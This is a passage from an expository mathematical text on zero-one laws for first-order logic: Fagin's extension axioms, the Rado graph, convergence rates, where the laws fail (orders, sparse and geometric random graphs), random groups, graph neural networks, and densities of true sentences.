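The density of a set of sentences depends on how one writes them. Counting the structures in which a sentence is true avoids this problem, because those structures are the same however one writes the sentence. The results are also much simpler than those about densities. Every first-order sentence about graphs is true in almost all large finite graphs or in almost none.

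The sentence "there is a triangle", meaning three vertices that are all joined to each other, has limiting probability 1. If we divide 30 vertices into ten separate groups of three, each group is a triangle with probability 1/8, independently of the others, so the probability that none of them is a triangle is (7/8)¹⁰, or about 0.26. With 99 vertices and 33 groups it is about 0.012, and it tends to 0 as the number of vertices grows. The probability that the whole graph has no triangle is much lower, because triangles can also have vertices in different groups.

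The sentence "some vertex is joined to all others" has limiting probability 0. Exchanging edges and non-edges turns it into the earlier example, "some vertex has no edges", which has the same limit.

For a finite set of relation symbols, let μₙ(σ) be the share of structures with domain {1, …, n} in which the sentence σ is true. For every first-order sentence σ in these symbols and =, μₙ(σ) tends to 0 or to 1 as n grows. Yu. V. Glebskii and three colleagues proved this in 1969, and Fagin proved it independently in *Probabilities on Finite Models* (1976). The language must not contain names for objects or symbols for functions. If it had a name c, the sentence "c has property P" would be true in exactly half of the structures for every n.

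### The extension axioms

Fagin's proof uses sentences called extension axioms. For graphs, the extension axiom for m vertices states that, however one divides any m vertices into two groups, some other vertex is joined to every vertex in the first group and to none in the second. With m = 2, this means that for any two vertices x and y, there is another vertex joined to both, one joined only to x, one only to y, and one to neither.

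Each of these axioms has limiting probability 1. Fix m vertices and a way to divide them. Any other vertex has the required edges with probability 1/2^m. There are n − m other vertices, and their chances are independent because they involve different edges. So they all fail with probability (1 − 2^(−m))^(n−m). There are C(n, m) ways to choose the m vertices, where C(n, m) is the binomial coefficient, and 2^m ways to divide them. The expected number of failures is therefore

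C(n, m) · 2^m · (1 − 2^(−m))^(n−m),

which Kim, Pikhurko and colleagues (2003), in *How Complex are Random Graphs in First Order Logic?*, use to find how large m can be in a graph of a given size. The probability of at least one failure is at most this expected number. As n grows, the binomial coefficient increases like a power of n while the last factor shrinks exponentially, so the product tends to 0.

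"Every two vertices have a common neighbour" follows from the axiom for m = 2. Any third vertex is joined to both members of a pair with probability 1/4, so the expected number of pairs without a common neighbour is

n(n − 1)/2 · (3/4)^(n−2).

This number first rises, to about 5 at eight vertices, because the number of pairs grows faster than each pair's chance of lacking a common neighbour falls. At 20 vertices it is down to 1.07, which is still above 1 and so gives no useful bound on the probability that such a pair exists. At 50 vertices it is 0.0012, so at most about one graph in 800 has a pair without a common neighbour.

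The axioms also determine the limiting probabilities of some properties that no first-order sentence expresses. They imply that every two vertices have a common neighbour, so almost all graphs are connected, meaning that one can get from any vertex to any other along edges. Applying the axioms repeatedly gives a copy of any fixed finite graph, vertex by vertex, inside almost every large one. Grädel (2012), in *Algorithmic Model Theory*, concludes that almost no graph is planar (drawable on paper without crossing edges), since a planar graph cannot contain five vertices that are all joined to each other. Other properties need separate arguments. Dawar and Grädel, in *Properties of almost all graphs and generalized quantifiers*, mention that almost all graphs have no symmetries and contain a cycle that visits every vertex once.

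The same argument works for other relations, with different probabilities. If P is a binary relation that need not be symmetric, each axiom specifies whether 2m + 1 relations hold for a new element y: P(x, y) and P(y, x) for each of the m old elements x, and P(y, y). Fagin's bound on the probability that a given axiom fails is then n^m · (1 − 2^(−(2m+1)))^(n−m), which also tends to 0.

### The countable random graph

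No finite graph satisfies all the extension axioms, because a graph with n vertices has no further vertex to satisfy the axiom for m = n. But some infinite graphs do. Suppose we toss a coin for every pair of positive integers and join the two if it lands heads. For any finite set of integers and any way to divide it in two, each integer outside the set has the same positive chance of having the required edges. There are infinitely many such integers, so with probability 1 at least one of them has those edges. There are only countably many finite sets and ways to divide them, so with probability 1 all the axioms hold.

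Grädel also constructs such a graph without tossing coins, by joining two different numbers i and j if the ith prime divides j or the jth prime divides i. The first three primes are 2, 3 and 5, so 10 is joined to 1 and 3 but not to 2. The product of the primes that correspond to the desired neighbours and one more very large prime is a vertex with the required edges. The large prime ensures that the number is not already in use.

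These two constructions give the same graph, up to the names of the vertices. In fact, any two countable graphs G and H that satisfy all the extension axioms are isomorphic, meaning that one can pair up their vertices so that all edges agree. The proof is a back-and-forth argument:

1. List the vertices of G and the vertices of H.
2. Take the first vertex of G that has no partner yet. It is joined to some of the vertices of G that already have partners and not to others. Since H satisfies the extension axioms, it has an unused vertex with the same pattern of edges to those partners. Pair the two vertices.
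3. Take the first vertex of H that has no partner yet, and find a partner for it in G in the same way.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 forever.

Every vertex on either list gets a partner after finitely many steps, and each new pair agrees with all the earlier ones about edges. If we went only from G to H, some vertices of H might never get a partner. The resulting unique graph is called the countable random graph or the Rado graph. Tossing coins to choose the edges of a countably infinite graph almost surely gives this graph, whereas the result for a finite graph usually differs each time.

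### From one infinite graph to large finite graphs

Let T be the theory whose axioms are the extension axioms, together with the statements that edges have no direction and that no vertex is joined to itself. T is complete. Otherwise there would be a sentence σ that T neither proves nor refutes, so σ would be true in some model of T and false in another. The Löwenheim–Skolem theorem lets us replace these infinite models with countable ones that agree with them on σ. But all countable models of T are isomorphic, so σ must have the same truth value in both, which is a contradiction.

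The zero-one law for finite graphs now follows from the completeness of T, which means that T proves either σ or ¬σ. Suppose T proves σ. The proof is finite, so it uses only finitely many axioms (this is the compactness step). In a finite graph, σ can fail only if at least one of these axioms fails. The probability that σ fails is therefore at most the sum of the probabilities that these axioms fail. There are finitely many of these probabilities and each tends to 0, so σ has limiting probability 1. If T instead proves ¬σ, the same argument gives ¬σ limiting probability 1, so σ has limiting probability 0.

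The proof also identifies the almost-sure theory, the set of sentences with limiting probability 1. A sentence belongs to it exactly when T proves it, or equivalently when it is true in the Rado graph. Kolaitis and Vardi, in *0-1 Laws for Fragments of Existential Second-Order Logic*, call the equivalence between truth in the Rado graph and limiting probability 1 the transfer theorem. Haim Gaifman had introduced an equivalent theory and proved it complete in 1964, but Fagin notes that Gaifman did not consider finite structures.

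A corollary of the zero-one law is that, for every first-order sentence, either the sentence or its negation has a model of every sufficiently large finite size. Fagin shows that this is true even if the language contains function symbols and constant symbols, although the zero-one law itself fails for such languages.

The theorem can also show that first-order logic cannot express a property. Grädel gives the example of graphs with an even number of edges. For n ≥ 2, exactly half of all graphs on n vertices have this property, so no first-order sentence is true in precisely these graphs.

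### Eliminating the quantifiers

Glebskii and colleagues prove the law by quantifier elimination, without using infinite structures or compactness. They first replace the innermost quantifier and its scope with a quantifier-free formula that is equivalent in almost all large structures. They then do the same with the next quantifier, until none are left.

For example, "some vertex is joined to all others" is

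∃x ∀y (y ≠ x → x is joined to y).

The part that begins with ∀y means that x is joined to every other vertex. By the extension axiom for one vertex, every x has another vertex it is not joined to. So this part is false for every x, and we can replace it with "false". The whole sentence then becomes "there is an x such that false", which is false, so its limiting probability is 0.

The replacement can also depend on the remaining variables. For example, "some z is joined to x but not to y" is equivalent to x ≠ y. No such z exists if x and y are the same vertex, and the extension axiom for two vertices guarantees one if they are different.

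Grädel proves a general theorem of this kind for formulas with at most k different variables. In graphs that satisfy the extension axioms for up to k − 1 vertices, whether such a formula is true of some chosen vertices depends only on which of them are equal and which are joined. A sentence has no free variables, so there are no chosen vertices, and the sentence is either true in all of these graphs or false in all of them.

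Completeness and compactness imply that finitely many axioms are enough to prove or refute any given sentence, but not which ones. Grädel's theorem identifies such axioms, so one can calculate how large a graph must be for the sentence's probability to be close to its limit.

### How large the graphs have to be

In the table, "vertices needed" is the graph size from which the expected number of failures of the extension axiom for k − 1 vertices stays below 0.01. From that size on, the share of graphs that satisfy any given sentence with k variables is within one percentage point of its limit.

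| Variables in the sentence (k) | Chance that a given vertex has the required edges | Vertices needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 13 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 48 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 153 |
| 5 | 1/16 | 448 |
| 6 | 1/32 | 1,229 |
| 11 | 1/1,024 | about 116,000 |
| 21 | about one in a million | about 390 million |

Each extra variable halves the chance that a vertex has the required edges, so it somewhat more than doubles the number of vertices needed. Kim and colleagues show that a random graph on n vertices very probably satisfies the extension axiom for m vertices when m is a little below log₂ n − 2 log₂(ln n). The number of vertices needed therefore grows roughly like m² · 2^m.

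These figures are worst cases, and many sentences approach their limits sooner. But even for a simple sentence, the limit can be misleading at sizes that seem large. The sentence "There are 20 vertices that are all joined to each other" has limiting probability 1. In a random graph on 1,000 vertices, however, the expected number of such groups is C(1000, 20)/2¹⁹⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, so the sentence is almost certainly false. The expected number does not reach 1 until about 6,000 vertices.

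The zero-one law applies to a fixed sentence as the graph grows. Naor, Nussboim and Tromer, in *Efficiently Constructible Huge Graphs that Preserve First Order Properties of Random Graphs*, also consider sentences that grow with the graph. They measure a sentence by its quantifier depth, the largest number of quantifiers nested inside one another. For graphs on N vertices, each sentence of depth up to about log₂ N is still almost certainly true or almost certainly false. This fails at about twice that depth, because for a suitable edge probability very close to 1/2, the probability that some group of about 2 log₂ N vertices are all joined to each other is between 1/4 and 3/4.

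Kim and colleagues found that the shallowest sentence that completely describes a random graph with n vertices also has a depth of about log₂ n. Such a sentence is true only in that graph and graphs isomorphic to it. Its limiting probability is still 0, because it is false in every graph with a different number of vertices.

Convergence can be far slower for other structures. In *The Tenacity of Zero-One Laws*, Spencer and St. John (2001) measure its speed with a two-player game on two random structures. In each round, Spoiler chooses an element of either structure and Duplicator must choose a matching element in the other. Duplicator can always survive k rounds exactly when the same sentences of depth k are true in both structures.

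One of their examples is a circular sequence of n bits in which each bit is 1 with probability n^(−0.4). A zero-one law holds for such sequences, but the number of rounds Duplicator can expect to survive grows at most in proportion to log\* n. Here log\* n is the number of times one must take the base-2 logarithm, starting from n, to get below 1. It is only 6 for 2^65,536, a number with nearly 20,000 digits.

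The speed of convergence also depends on whether structures that differ only in the labels of their elements are counted separately, as they have been so far. Fagin proves that counting them as one leaves every limit unchanged but can slow convergence. Suppose the language has a single property U. "Everything has property U" is true in one of the 2ⁿ labelled structures with n elements. Without labels, only the number of elements with property U matters, so the sentence is true in one of n + 1 structures. At n = 20, it is true in about one in a million labelled structures and one in 21 unlabelled structures.

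### Almost all finite structures and all finite structures

An algorithm can decide whether a sentence has limiting probability 0 or 1. The simplest one lists proofs from T until it finds one of the sentence or of its negation, which must happen because T is complete.

A more practical method is to evaluate the sentence in the Rado graph. To check "there is a vertex x such that …" when m different vertices have already been chosen, a program needs to try only m + 2^m cases. Either x is one of the m vertices, or it is a new vertex with one of the 2^m patterns of edges to them. The extension axioms guarantee that every pattern occurs. The program can try the cases one after another, so it only has to store the edges among the vertices chosen so far. For q nested quantifiers that is at most q(q − 1)/2 bits, although trying every case can take exponentially long.

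The problem therefore belongs to PSPACE, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve using memory that grows at most like a power of the input's length. Grandjean (1983), in *Complexity of the first-order theory of almost all finite structures*, proved that it is PSPACE-complete, which means that one can efficiently translate every problem in PSPACE into it. One such problem is deciding whether a propositional formula with quantifiers over truth values is true, such as "for every p there is a q such that p ∨ q". The translation fixes a vertex a, replaces each propositional variable with the statement that a corresponding vertex is joined to a, and quantifies over that vertex instead of the variable. Almost surely some vertices are joined to a and others are not, so both truth values are available. The resulting sentence has limiting probability 1 exactly when the propositional formula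 is true. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for either problem.

Deciding whether a sentence is true in all finite structures sounds similar, but no algorithm can do it if the language has at least one binary relation symbol. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved this in 1950. For any computer program M, one can write a first-order sentence φ that describes a complete run of M, from start to halt. The elements of the structure stand in a linear order and serve both as moments in time and as memory cells. Other relations record what each cell contains at each moment. If M halts, its run provides a finite structure in which φ is true. If M never halts, there is no such structure, and ¬φ is true in all finite structures. An algorithm that could recognise the sentences true in all finite structures would therefore solve the halting problem. (A single binary relation is enough, because it can encode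 all the others.)

| Sentences true in | Can an algorithm list them? | Can an algorithm decide them? | A sentence that is not in the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| all structures | yes | no | – |
| all finite structures | no | no | "if < is a linear order, it has a last element" |
| almost all finite structures | yes | yes | "< is not a linear order" |

Trakhtenbrot's theorem is compatible with the decidability of the almost-sure theory because the structures that make his problem hard are extremely rare. The sentence φ requires a linear order. A random binary relation on five elements is a strict linear order in 120 of 2²⁵ cases, or about one in 280,000. On ten elements the chance is about one in 3.5 × 10²³. So φ has limiting probability 0 whether or not M halts, and an algorithm can determine this without analyzing M. Confirming that ¬φ is true in all finite structures, however, requires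 ruling out even a single exception of any size, which is as hard as proving that M never halts.

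## Where zero-one laws hold and where they fail

The zero-one law for first-order logic holds because each new element gives a given pattern of relations another independent chance, with fixed probability, to occur. Changing the language, the logic or the distribution can make the law fail. Sometimes a weaker limit law still holds, under which every sentence has a limiting probability, but not necessarily 0 or 1. In other cases, some sentences have no limiting probability.

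### Constants, functions and order

In a language with a binary relation R and a name c for one of the elements, the sentence R(c,c) has probability 1/2 at every size because it depends on a single coin toss, as "c has property P" does. A limit law still holds. Given the outcome for R(c,c), the extension axioms determine everything else, so the only possible limits are 0, 1/2 and 1. With two names, c and d, there are four such tosses, for R(c,c), R(c,d), R(d,c) and R(d,d), and every limit is a multiple of 1/16.

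*Towards realistic large random models of labeled transition systems* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2026) found the same effect in random models of software, which consist of program states and the possible transitions between them. If each state is independently an initial state with a suitable probability, a zero-one law holds for linear temporal logic, which describes the possible runs of a program. If there is exactly one initial state, only a limit law holds, because the truth of a formula depends on that state's random properties.

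A function symbol causes a different problem. Let f be a random function that sends each of the n elements to any of the n elements with equal probability. The sentence "f has no fixed point", or ∀x (f(x) ≠ x), has probability

(1 − 1/n)ⁿ → 1/e ≈ 0.368.

The corresponding sentence about a relation, "no element is related to itself", has probability 1/2ⁿ, which tends to 0, because R(x,x) has probability 1/2 however many elements there are. For a function, f(x) = x has probability 1/n for each of the n elements, so the expected number of fixed points is 1 at every size.

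With a built-in order, the elements are 1 to n in their usual order, and only R is random. The zero-one law fails because a sentence can use the order to pick out the first element, and "the first element is related to itself" has probability 1/2. The limit law fails too, since the probabilities of some sentences do not converge as n grows.

Each element y determines a random set S(y), which consists of all x with R(x,y). S(y) can contain any of 2ᵃ combinations of the first a elements, and if n is large enough compared with 2ᵃ, every combination probably occurs for some y. Let a be the largest number for which they all occur. First-order logic can define a as the last element such that, for every y and every z among the first a elements, some S(y′) agrees with S(y) on the first a elements except at z. This condition ensures that every combination occurs, because changing one element at a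 time leads from any combination to any other. First-order logic can also express that a is even, by stating that some S(y) contains the first element but not the ath, and exactly one of any two neighbours among the first a elements.

The value of a rises by one roughly every time n doubles. At 1,000 elements, a is 7 with probability about 94 per cent, and at 2,200 elements it is 8 with probability about 95 per cent. The probability that a is even therefore keeps swinging between near 0 and near 1.

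Many other built-in conditions preserve the zero-one law. Badia, Caicedo and Noguera (2023), in *Asymptotic Truth-Value Laws in Many-Valued Logics*, use a theorem by Oberschelp showing that the law holds under conditions in which each occurrence of a relation involves all the variables, such as symmetry. Symmetry ties R(x,y) to R(y,x) but leaves different pairs of elements independent. The theorem does not cover transitivity, which every order must satisfy, because transitivity ties together the three pairs formed by x, y and z.

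### Stronger logics

First-order logic cannot express that a graph is connected, because a path between two vertices can have any length. Fixed-point logic can, because it allows definitions that repeat a first-order step until nothing changes, such as "start with x, then keep adding the neighbours of everything reached so far".

The zero-one law holds for fixed-point logic. Kolaitis and Vardi proved it for a stronger infinitary logic, which allows infinitely long conjunctions and disjunctions as long as each formula uses only finitely many variables. By Grädel's quantifier elimination, in almost all large graphs the truth of a formula with k variables depends only on which of the chosen vertices are equal and which are joined by edges. There are only finitely many such patterns for k vertices, so an infinite conjunction reduces to a finite one. For the same reason, a repeated definition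 stops changing after a number of steps that does not depend on the size of the graph. In the example, two steps are almost always enough, because any two vertices have a common neighbour.

The restriction on variables is essential. Without it, one could write the infinite disjunction "there are exactly two elements, or exactly four, or exactly six …", which is true at every even size and false at every odd size. Each part is a first-order sentence, but the parts for larger sizes need more variables, with no upper limit.

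Second-order logic can express evenness in a finite sentence because it can quantify over relations. The number of elements is even exactly when some symmetric relation pairs each element with exactly one other. Monadic second-order logic, which can quantify over sets but not over other relations, also violates the zero-one law. Matt Kaufmann and Saharon Shelah proved that its sentences can encode arithmetic inside a random graph, so one can construct sentences whose probabilities oscillate.

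*First-Order Logic with Equicardinality in Random Graphs* (Haber, Hershko and colleagues, 2025) reviews logics between these extremes, which add a single graph property to first-order logic. Formulas can then apply the property to the whole graph and to any graph they define inside it, such as the neighbours of x with the edges between them. The zero-one law still holds if the added property is connectivity, planarity, rigidity (having no symmetries) or colourability with a fixed number of colours. For connectivity, this follows from the law for fixed-point logic, which can express connectivity.

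The law fails if the added property is Hamiltonicity, which means having a cycle that visits every vertex once. Hamiltonicity itself has limiting probability 1, so the failure must come from applying it to other graphs that formulas can define. Let A and B be two sets of vertices defined by formulas, with any shared vertices removed from both, and consider the graph whose edges join every vertex in A to every vertex in B. If both sets have at least two vertices, this graph is Hamiltonian exactly when they have the same size. Formulas can therefore use Hamiltonicity to test whether two sets have the same size. The law also fails for perfect matching (whether the vertices can be divided into joined pairs) and regularity (whether all vertices have equally many neighbours), because both allow the same test.

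Whether a sentence that compares sizes is true can depend on whether the number of vertices, n, is even. One example, when every edge has probability 1/2, is "some vertex is joined to exactly half of the other vertices". If n is even, the sentence is false because n − 1 is odd. If n is odd, each vertex has a probability of about 0.8/√n of being joined to exactly half of the others. The expected number of such vertices is then about 0.8√n, and the probability that there is at least one tends to 1.

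Haber and colleagues prove that comparing the sizes of two definable sets is enough to encode arithmetic on a set of about ln n vertices, for every fixed edge probability strictly between 0 and 1. This explains all the known cases in which adding a property has this effect. Fayolle, Grumbach and Tollu had already shown that the zero-one law still holds if the definitions of the two sets may not refer to other chosen vertices. In a random graph, such a definition almost surely picks out either every vertex or none, so the comparison is trivial.

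### Sparse random graphs

Any fixed edge probability strictly between 0 and 1 gives every sentence the same limit as 1/2 does, because each pattern of edges still has a fixed positive probability. The situation changes if the edge probability falls as the graph grows. With probability n^(−α), a group of v vertices with e specified edges between them has an expected number of copies proportional to

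n^(v − αe).

This tends to infinity if v is greater than αe and to 0 if v is less than αe. It stays constant if they are equal, like the expected number of fixed points of a random function.

When α = 2/3, the exponent for four vertices all joined to each other by six edges is 4 − 6 · 2/3 = 0. There are about n⁴/24 ways to choose the four vertices, and each choice has all six edges with probability n⁻⁴, so the expected number of copies tends to 1/24. The distribution of the number of copies approaches a Poisson distribution with mean 1/24, as is usual for counts of many unlikely, nearly independent events. The probability of at least one copy therefore tends to 1 − e^(−1/24), or about 0.041, so the zero-one law fails.

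The exponent can be 0 only if α = v/e, a rational number. Shelah and Joel Spencer proved in 1988 that for α between 0 and 1 the zero-one law holds exactly when α is irrational. Their theorem covers all first-order sentences, not just those about whether a small graph exists, but similar exponents appear when counting the ways to add new vertices to chosen ones. For example, if α = 1/√2 ≈ 0.707, a vertex has about n^0.29 neighbours, while the expected number of common neighbours of two given vertices is about n^(−0.41). The sentence "every vertex has a neighbour" therefore has limiting probability 1, while "every two vertices have a common neighbour" has limiting probability 0. When the edge probability is fixed, the second sentence also has limiting probability 1.

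Demin and Zhukovskii (2024), in *First order complexity of finite random structures*, summarise the results for other values of α:

| Edge probability | Limit law | Zero-one law | Example of a limiting probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| fixed, between 0 and 1 | yes | yes | every two vertices have a common neighbour: 1 |
| n^(−α), α irrational and below 1 | yes | yes | the same, for α = 1/√2: 0 |
| n^(−α), α rational and below 1 | no | no | four vertices all joined to each other, for α = 2/3: 0.041 |
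| 1/n | yes | no | there is a triangle: 0.154 |
| n^(−α), α = 1 + 1/k for a whole number k | yes | no | there is an edge, for α = 2: 0.393 |
| n^(−α), any other α above 1 | yes | yes | there is an edge, for α = 3: 0 |

For rational α below 1, some sentences have a limiting probability, as the example shows, but Shelah and Spencer constructed others that have none. When α is above 1, almost every graph consists of small separate trees. A tree with k edges has k + 1 vertices, so its exponent is 0 when α = 1 + 1/k.

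If the edge probability is c/n for a constant c, the limiting probability that a random graph contains a triangle is 1 − e^(−c³/6), which varies continuously with c. Larrauri, Müller and Noy found that once c reaches a certain value, the limiting probabilities of first-order sentences come arbitrarily close to every number between 0 and 1.

The distribution can also be uniform over the graphs that satisfy a first-order sentence φ. For example, if φ is "every vertex has exactly three neighbours", this gives random 3-regular graphs. Demin and Zhukovskii prove that no algorithm can list all the sentences φ for which the resulting random graphs obey the zero-one law. For unrestricted random graphs, by contrast, an algorithm can determine the limiting probability of any first-order sentence.

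### Random geometric graphs

In a random geometric graph, the vertices are random points in some space, and two points are joined if they are less than r apart. The edges are no longer independent. If two points are more than 2r apart, no third point can be joined to both, so the extension axiom for two vertices fails.

Gregory McColm proved that the zero-one law nevertheless holds on a circle for every constant r, and conjectured that it also holds in higher dimensions. In 2006 Spencer and Amit Agarwal refuted the conjecture for the flat torus, a square whose opposite sides are glued together, but they still expected a limit law to hold. In *Disproving the Limit Law for Random Geometric Graphs* (2022), Haber, Hershko and Müller proved that the limit law also fails there for every constant r below 0.1.

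Their proof first recovers distances from edges. An edge between x and y means that they are less than r apart. If two formulas approximate "less than s apart" and "less than t apart", then "some z is less than s from x and less than t from y" approximates "x and y are less than s + t apart". When s is greater than t, "every z less than t from y is less than s from x" approximates "x and y are less than s − t apart". Haber, Hershko and Müller also construct a formula for the distance √3 · r. Adding and subtracting r and √3 · r gives distances as close as desired to any distance.

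With distances available, they find a formula about three vertices that each triple satisfies in an approximately Poisson number of ways. These numbers are nearly independent across triples, so they can be used as new coin tosses to encode arbitrary graphs inside the geometric one. The last step follows Shelah and Spencer's argument for rational α. It uses the encoded graphs to write a sentence about the number of vertices, and the probability of this sentence does not converge.

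### Random groups

A similar law holds for random groups, with a free group in the role of the Rado graph. A group is a set with an associative multiplication, an identity element 1 and an inverse for each element. The elements of a free group are words in some generators and their inverses, and two words are equal only if cancelling pairs such as aa⁻¹ makes them the same. Setting some of these words, called relators, equal to 1 gives other groups.

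*Sentences over Random Groups I* (Massalha, 2024) uses a model by Mikhail Gromov in which the relators are random words of length l. If there are N possible words, Nᵈ of them are drawn, where d is called the density, and l then goes to infinity. With two generators, length 20 and density 1/4, there are about 3.5 billion possible words and 243 relators. The group almost surely has at most two elements when the density is above 1/2, because there are so many relators, and is almost surely infinite when the density is below 1/2.

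Julia Knight asked in 2013 whether a first-order sentence is true in almost all random groups with a fixed number of relators exactly when it is true in free groups with at least two generators. These free groups all satisfy the same first-order sentences. For the density model of random groups, Kharlampovich and Sklinos proved the equivalence at densities below 1/16 for sentences whose quantifiers are all universal or all existential (*First-order sentences in random groups I*, 2021). Massalha extended this to all densities below 1/2.

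The main step is to show that, for any given system of equations, every solution in the random group almost surely comes from a solution in the free group. For example, the only solution of x² = 1 in a free group is x = 1, so almost no random group has another element that is its own inverse. Conversely, if some elements of the free group satisfy a system of equations and inequations, the equations remain true in the random group. The inequations almost surely do too, because a fixed word cannot equal 1 once the relators are much longer than it is. *First-order theory of torsion-free Tarski monsters* (2025) proves a version of the one-quantifier result that starts from any torsion-free hyperbolic group, not just a free group.

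In *First-order sentences in random groups III*, Kharlampovich, Miasnikov and Sklinos (2025) removed the restriction on quantifiers. Below density 1/2, a first-order sentence is almost surely true in a random group if and only if it is true in a non-abelian free group. This is a zero-one law, since either the sentence or its negation is true in the free group. The theory of non-abelian free groups is also decidable, so an algorithm can determine whether the limiting probability is 0 or 1. No single random group has to satisfy all the sentences that are true in these free groups, just as no finite graph satisfies all the extension axioms.

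### Other truth values and numbers

Badia and colleagues replace true and false with any finite set of truth values that has operations for "and" and "or". Each sentence almost surely takes one particular value. That value does not depend on the probabilities of the individual truth values, as long as none is 0. They prove this by replacing each relation R with several ordinary relations, one for each truth value R can take, and applying the classical zero-one law to those.

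A similar law holds for Łukasiewicz logic, whose truth values are all the real numbers from 0 to 1. As random structures grow, the value of each sentence approaches a fixed limit. In this logic, ¬ changes a value v to 1 − v, ∨ takes the larger of two values, and ∀ takes the lowest value over all elements. For example, suppose each P(x) is a random number between 0 and 1 in the sentence ∀x (P(x) ∨ ¬P(x)). The value of P(x) ∨ ¬P(x) is never below 1/2, but in a large structure it comes very close to 1/2 for some element. With 100 elements and uniformly distributed values, the sentence has an average value of about 0.505, and its limit is 1/2. Every rational number from 0 to 1 is the limiting value of some sentence, but it is not known whether any irrational number is.

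Benedikt and Zhukovskii (2026), in *A logical approach to concentration*, extend zero-one laws from sentences to terms, which compute a number from a graph using sums, averages, maxima, minima and suitable functions. They prove that every term either is almost surely 0 or concentrates, meaning that its value divided by its mean tends to 1. This holds for fixed edge probabilities and for n^(−α) with α irrational and between 0 and 1. The number of triangles, for example, is a term that concentrates. In a random graph with edge probability 1/2, its standard deviation falls from 4.3 per cent of its mean at 100 vertices to 0.42 per cent at 1,000. A first-order sentence corresponds to a term whose value is 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. Such a term can concentrate only if one of the two values becomes almost certain, so the theorem implies both Fagin's law and the zero-one part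 of Shelah and Spencer's.

The functions must not magnify small relative errors, which rules out unrestricted subtraction. When the edge probability is 1/2, the number of edges concentrates around n(n − 1)/4, but the difference between the two has mean 0 and standard deviation about 0.35n, so it does not concentrate. The sine of the number of edges does not converge either, because a change that is small relative to that number can move the sine anywhere between −1 and 1.

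Averaging has a similar effect in graph neural networks, which assign numbers to each vertex and update them, layer by layer, using the numbers of its neighbours. If the initial numbers are random and independent, the average over a vertex's many neighbours is close to the same value everywhere in a large random graph. Each later layer then averages nearly equal numbers, so the output hardly depends on the graph. *Zero-One Laws of Graph Neural Networks* (Adam-Day, Iliant and Ceylan, 2023) uses this to prove a zero-one law for networks, trained or untrained, that sort graphs into two classes, unless the limiting value lies exactly on the boundary between the classes. *Almost Surely Asymptotically Constant Graph Neural Networks* (Adam-Day, Benedikt and colleagues, 2024) extends the result to numerical outputs, to weighted averages such as attention, and to several kinds of sparse graph. In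 its experiments on random graphs of up to 10,000 vertices, the outputs quickly became almost constant. Networks that add the neighbours' numbers instead of averaging them can avoid this, because the sums keep growing with the graph.

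## Truth in complete and decidable theories

When a zero-one law holds, the almost-sure theory is complete. The sentences true in a given structure also form a complete theory. A complete theory decides every sentence, so the densities of true and false sentences add up to 1 if they exist. The individual densities depend on the language.

### One theory, many densities

Suppose the only atomic sentences are ⊤, which is true, and ⊥, which is false, and the only connective is implication. Let the size of a sentence be its number of atoms, and let F, T and P be the generating functions for all sentences, the true ones and the false ones. Apart from the second atom, the equations are those for tautologies in one variable:

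F = 2x + F²,  P = x + TP,  T = F − P.

The nearest singularity is now at x = 1/8. Writing s for √(1 − 8x), we get F = (1 − s)/2 and

P = [√(3 + 2s − s²) − 1 − s] / 4.

Near s = 0, F has the linear term −(1/2)s and P has the linear term −(1/4)(1 − 1/√3)s. The share of false sentences tends to the ratio of P's coefficient to F's, which is (3 − √3)/6, so the share of true sentences tends to (3 + √3)/6, about 0.789. Of the 16 sentences with three atoms, 12 are true, and of the 80 with four atoms, 61 are true.

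With more atoms, the density of true sentences depends only on the fraction f of atoms that are false. It equals ½(1 + 1/√(1 + 4f)), which falls from 1 when every atom is true to 0.724 when every atom is false. The value 0.724 is also the density of tautologies in one variable p, since an implication formula in p is a tautology exactly when it is true for p false.

We can also read ⊤ and ⊥ as two variables, p and q. Then 78.9 per cent of long formulas are true when p is true and q is false. Kostrzycka and Zaionc give a density of 51.9 per cent for formulas that are true under all four assignments.

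The same method works for other connectives:

| Connectives | Atoms | Density of true sentences |
|---|---|---|
| → | ⊤, ⊥ | 0.789 |
| → | ⊥ | 0.724 |
| NAND | ⊤, ⊥ | √(2/5) ≈ 0.632 |
| ¬, ∧, ∨ | ⊤, ⊥ | 1/2 |
| NOR | ⊤, ⊥ | 1 − √(2/5) ≈ 0.368 |
| ↔ | ⊥ | none |

In the last row, a sentence is true exactly when it has an even number of atoms, so the share of true sentences alternates between 0 and 1. A theory can therefore be complete and very easy to decide even though its true sentences have no density.

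### Why half of all sentences are almost surely true

The value 1/2 for "not", "and" and "or" is exact at every size. Exchanging ∧ with ∨ and ⊤ with ⊥, as in the earlier argument that tautologies and contradictions are equally common in this language, turns any sentence into its dual, which has the opposite truth value. For example, (⊤ ∨ ⊥) ∧ ¬⊥ is true and its dual, (⊥ ∧ ⊤) ∨ ¬⊤, is false. The dual has the same size, and taking the dual twice gives back the original, so duality pairs each true sentence with a false one of the same size.

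A similar pairing works for first-order sentences about one random binary relation R. Each of the n² ordered pairs, including pairs (x,x), belongs to R with probability 1/2. The language has ¬, ∧ and ∨ but no equality sign. The connectives ∧ and ∨ have the same weight, and so do the quantifiers ∀ and ∃. Exchanging ∧ with ∨ and ∀ with ∃ in a sentence σ, while leaving the atomic formulas R(x,y) unchanged, gives its dual σᵈ.

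1. Moving a negation inward through σ exchanges ∧ with ∨ and ∀ with ∃, and negates each atomic formula. So σᵈ is true of R exactly when σ is false of the complement of R, the relation that holds wherever R does not.
2. Taking complements pairs up the structures with n elements, so a random relation and its complement have the same distribution. The probability of σᵈ is therefore 1 minus the probability of σ, for every n.
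3. By the zero-one law, both probabilities tend to 0 or 1. Exactly one of σ and σᵈ is therefore almost surely true.
4. σ and σᵈ have the same size, and the dual of σᵈ is σ. Duality thus pairs the almost surely true sentences of each size with the almost surely false ones.

Sentences of each size can be paired so that one is almost surely true and the other almost surely false, so exactly half of them are almost surely true. One such pair is ∀x ∃y R(x,y), "everything is related to something", which is almost surely true, and ∃x ∀y R(x,y), "something is related to everything", which is almost surely false.

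This is an inference from Fagin's zero-one law and the standard duality of the quantifiers. It combines the two notions of density because random structures determine which sentences count as true, and asymptotic density measures how common those sentences are.

The argument does not depend on how we write variables, so it works for unary indices, binary indices and named variables. It also applies to Bendkowski's language for set theory, if its connectives are "not", "and" and "or" and we read ∈ as a random relation. Steps 1 and 4 also show that valid and contradictory sentences are equally common at every size in this language, so at most half of the sentences of each size can be valid.

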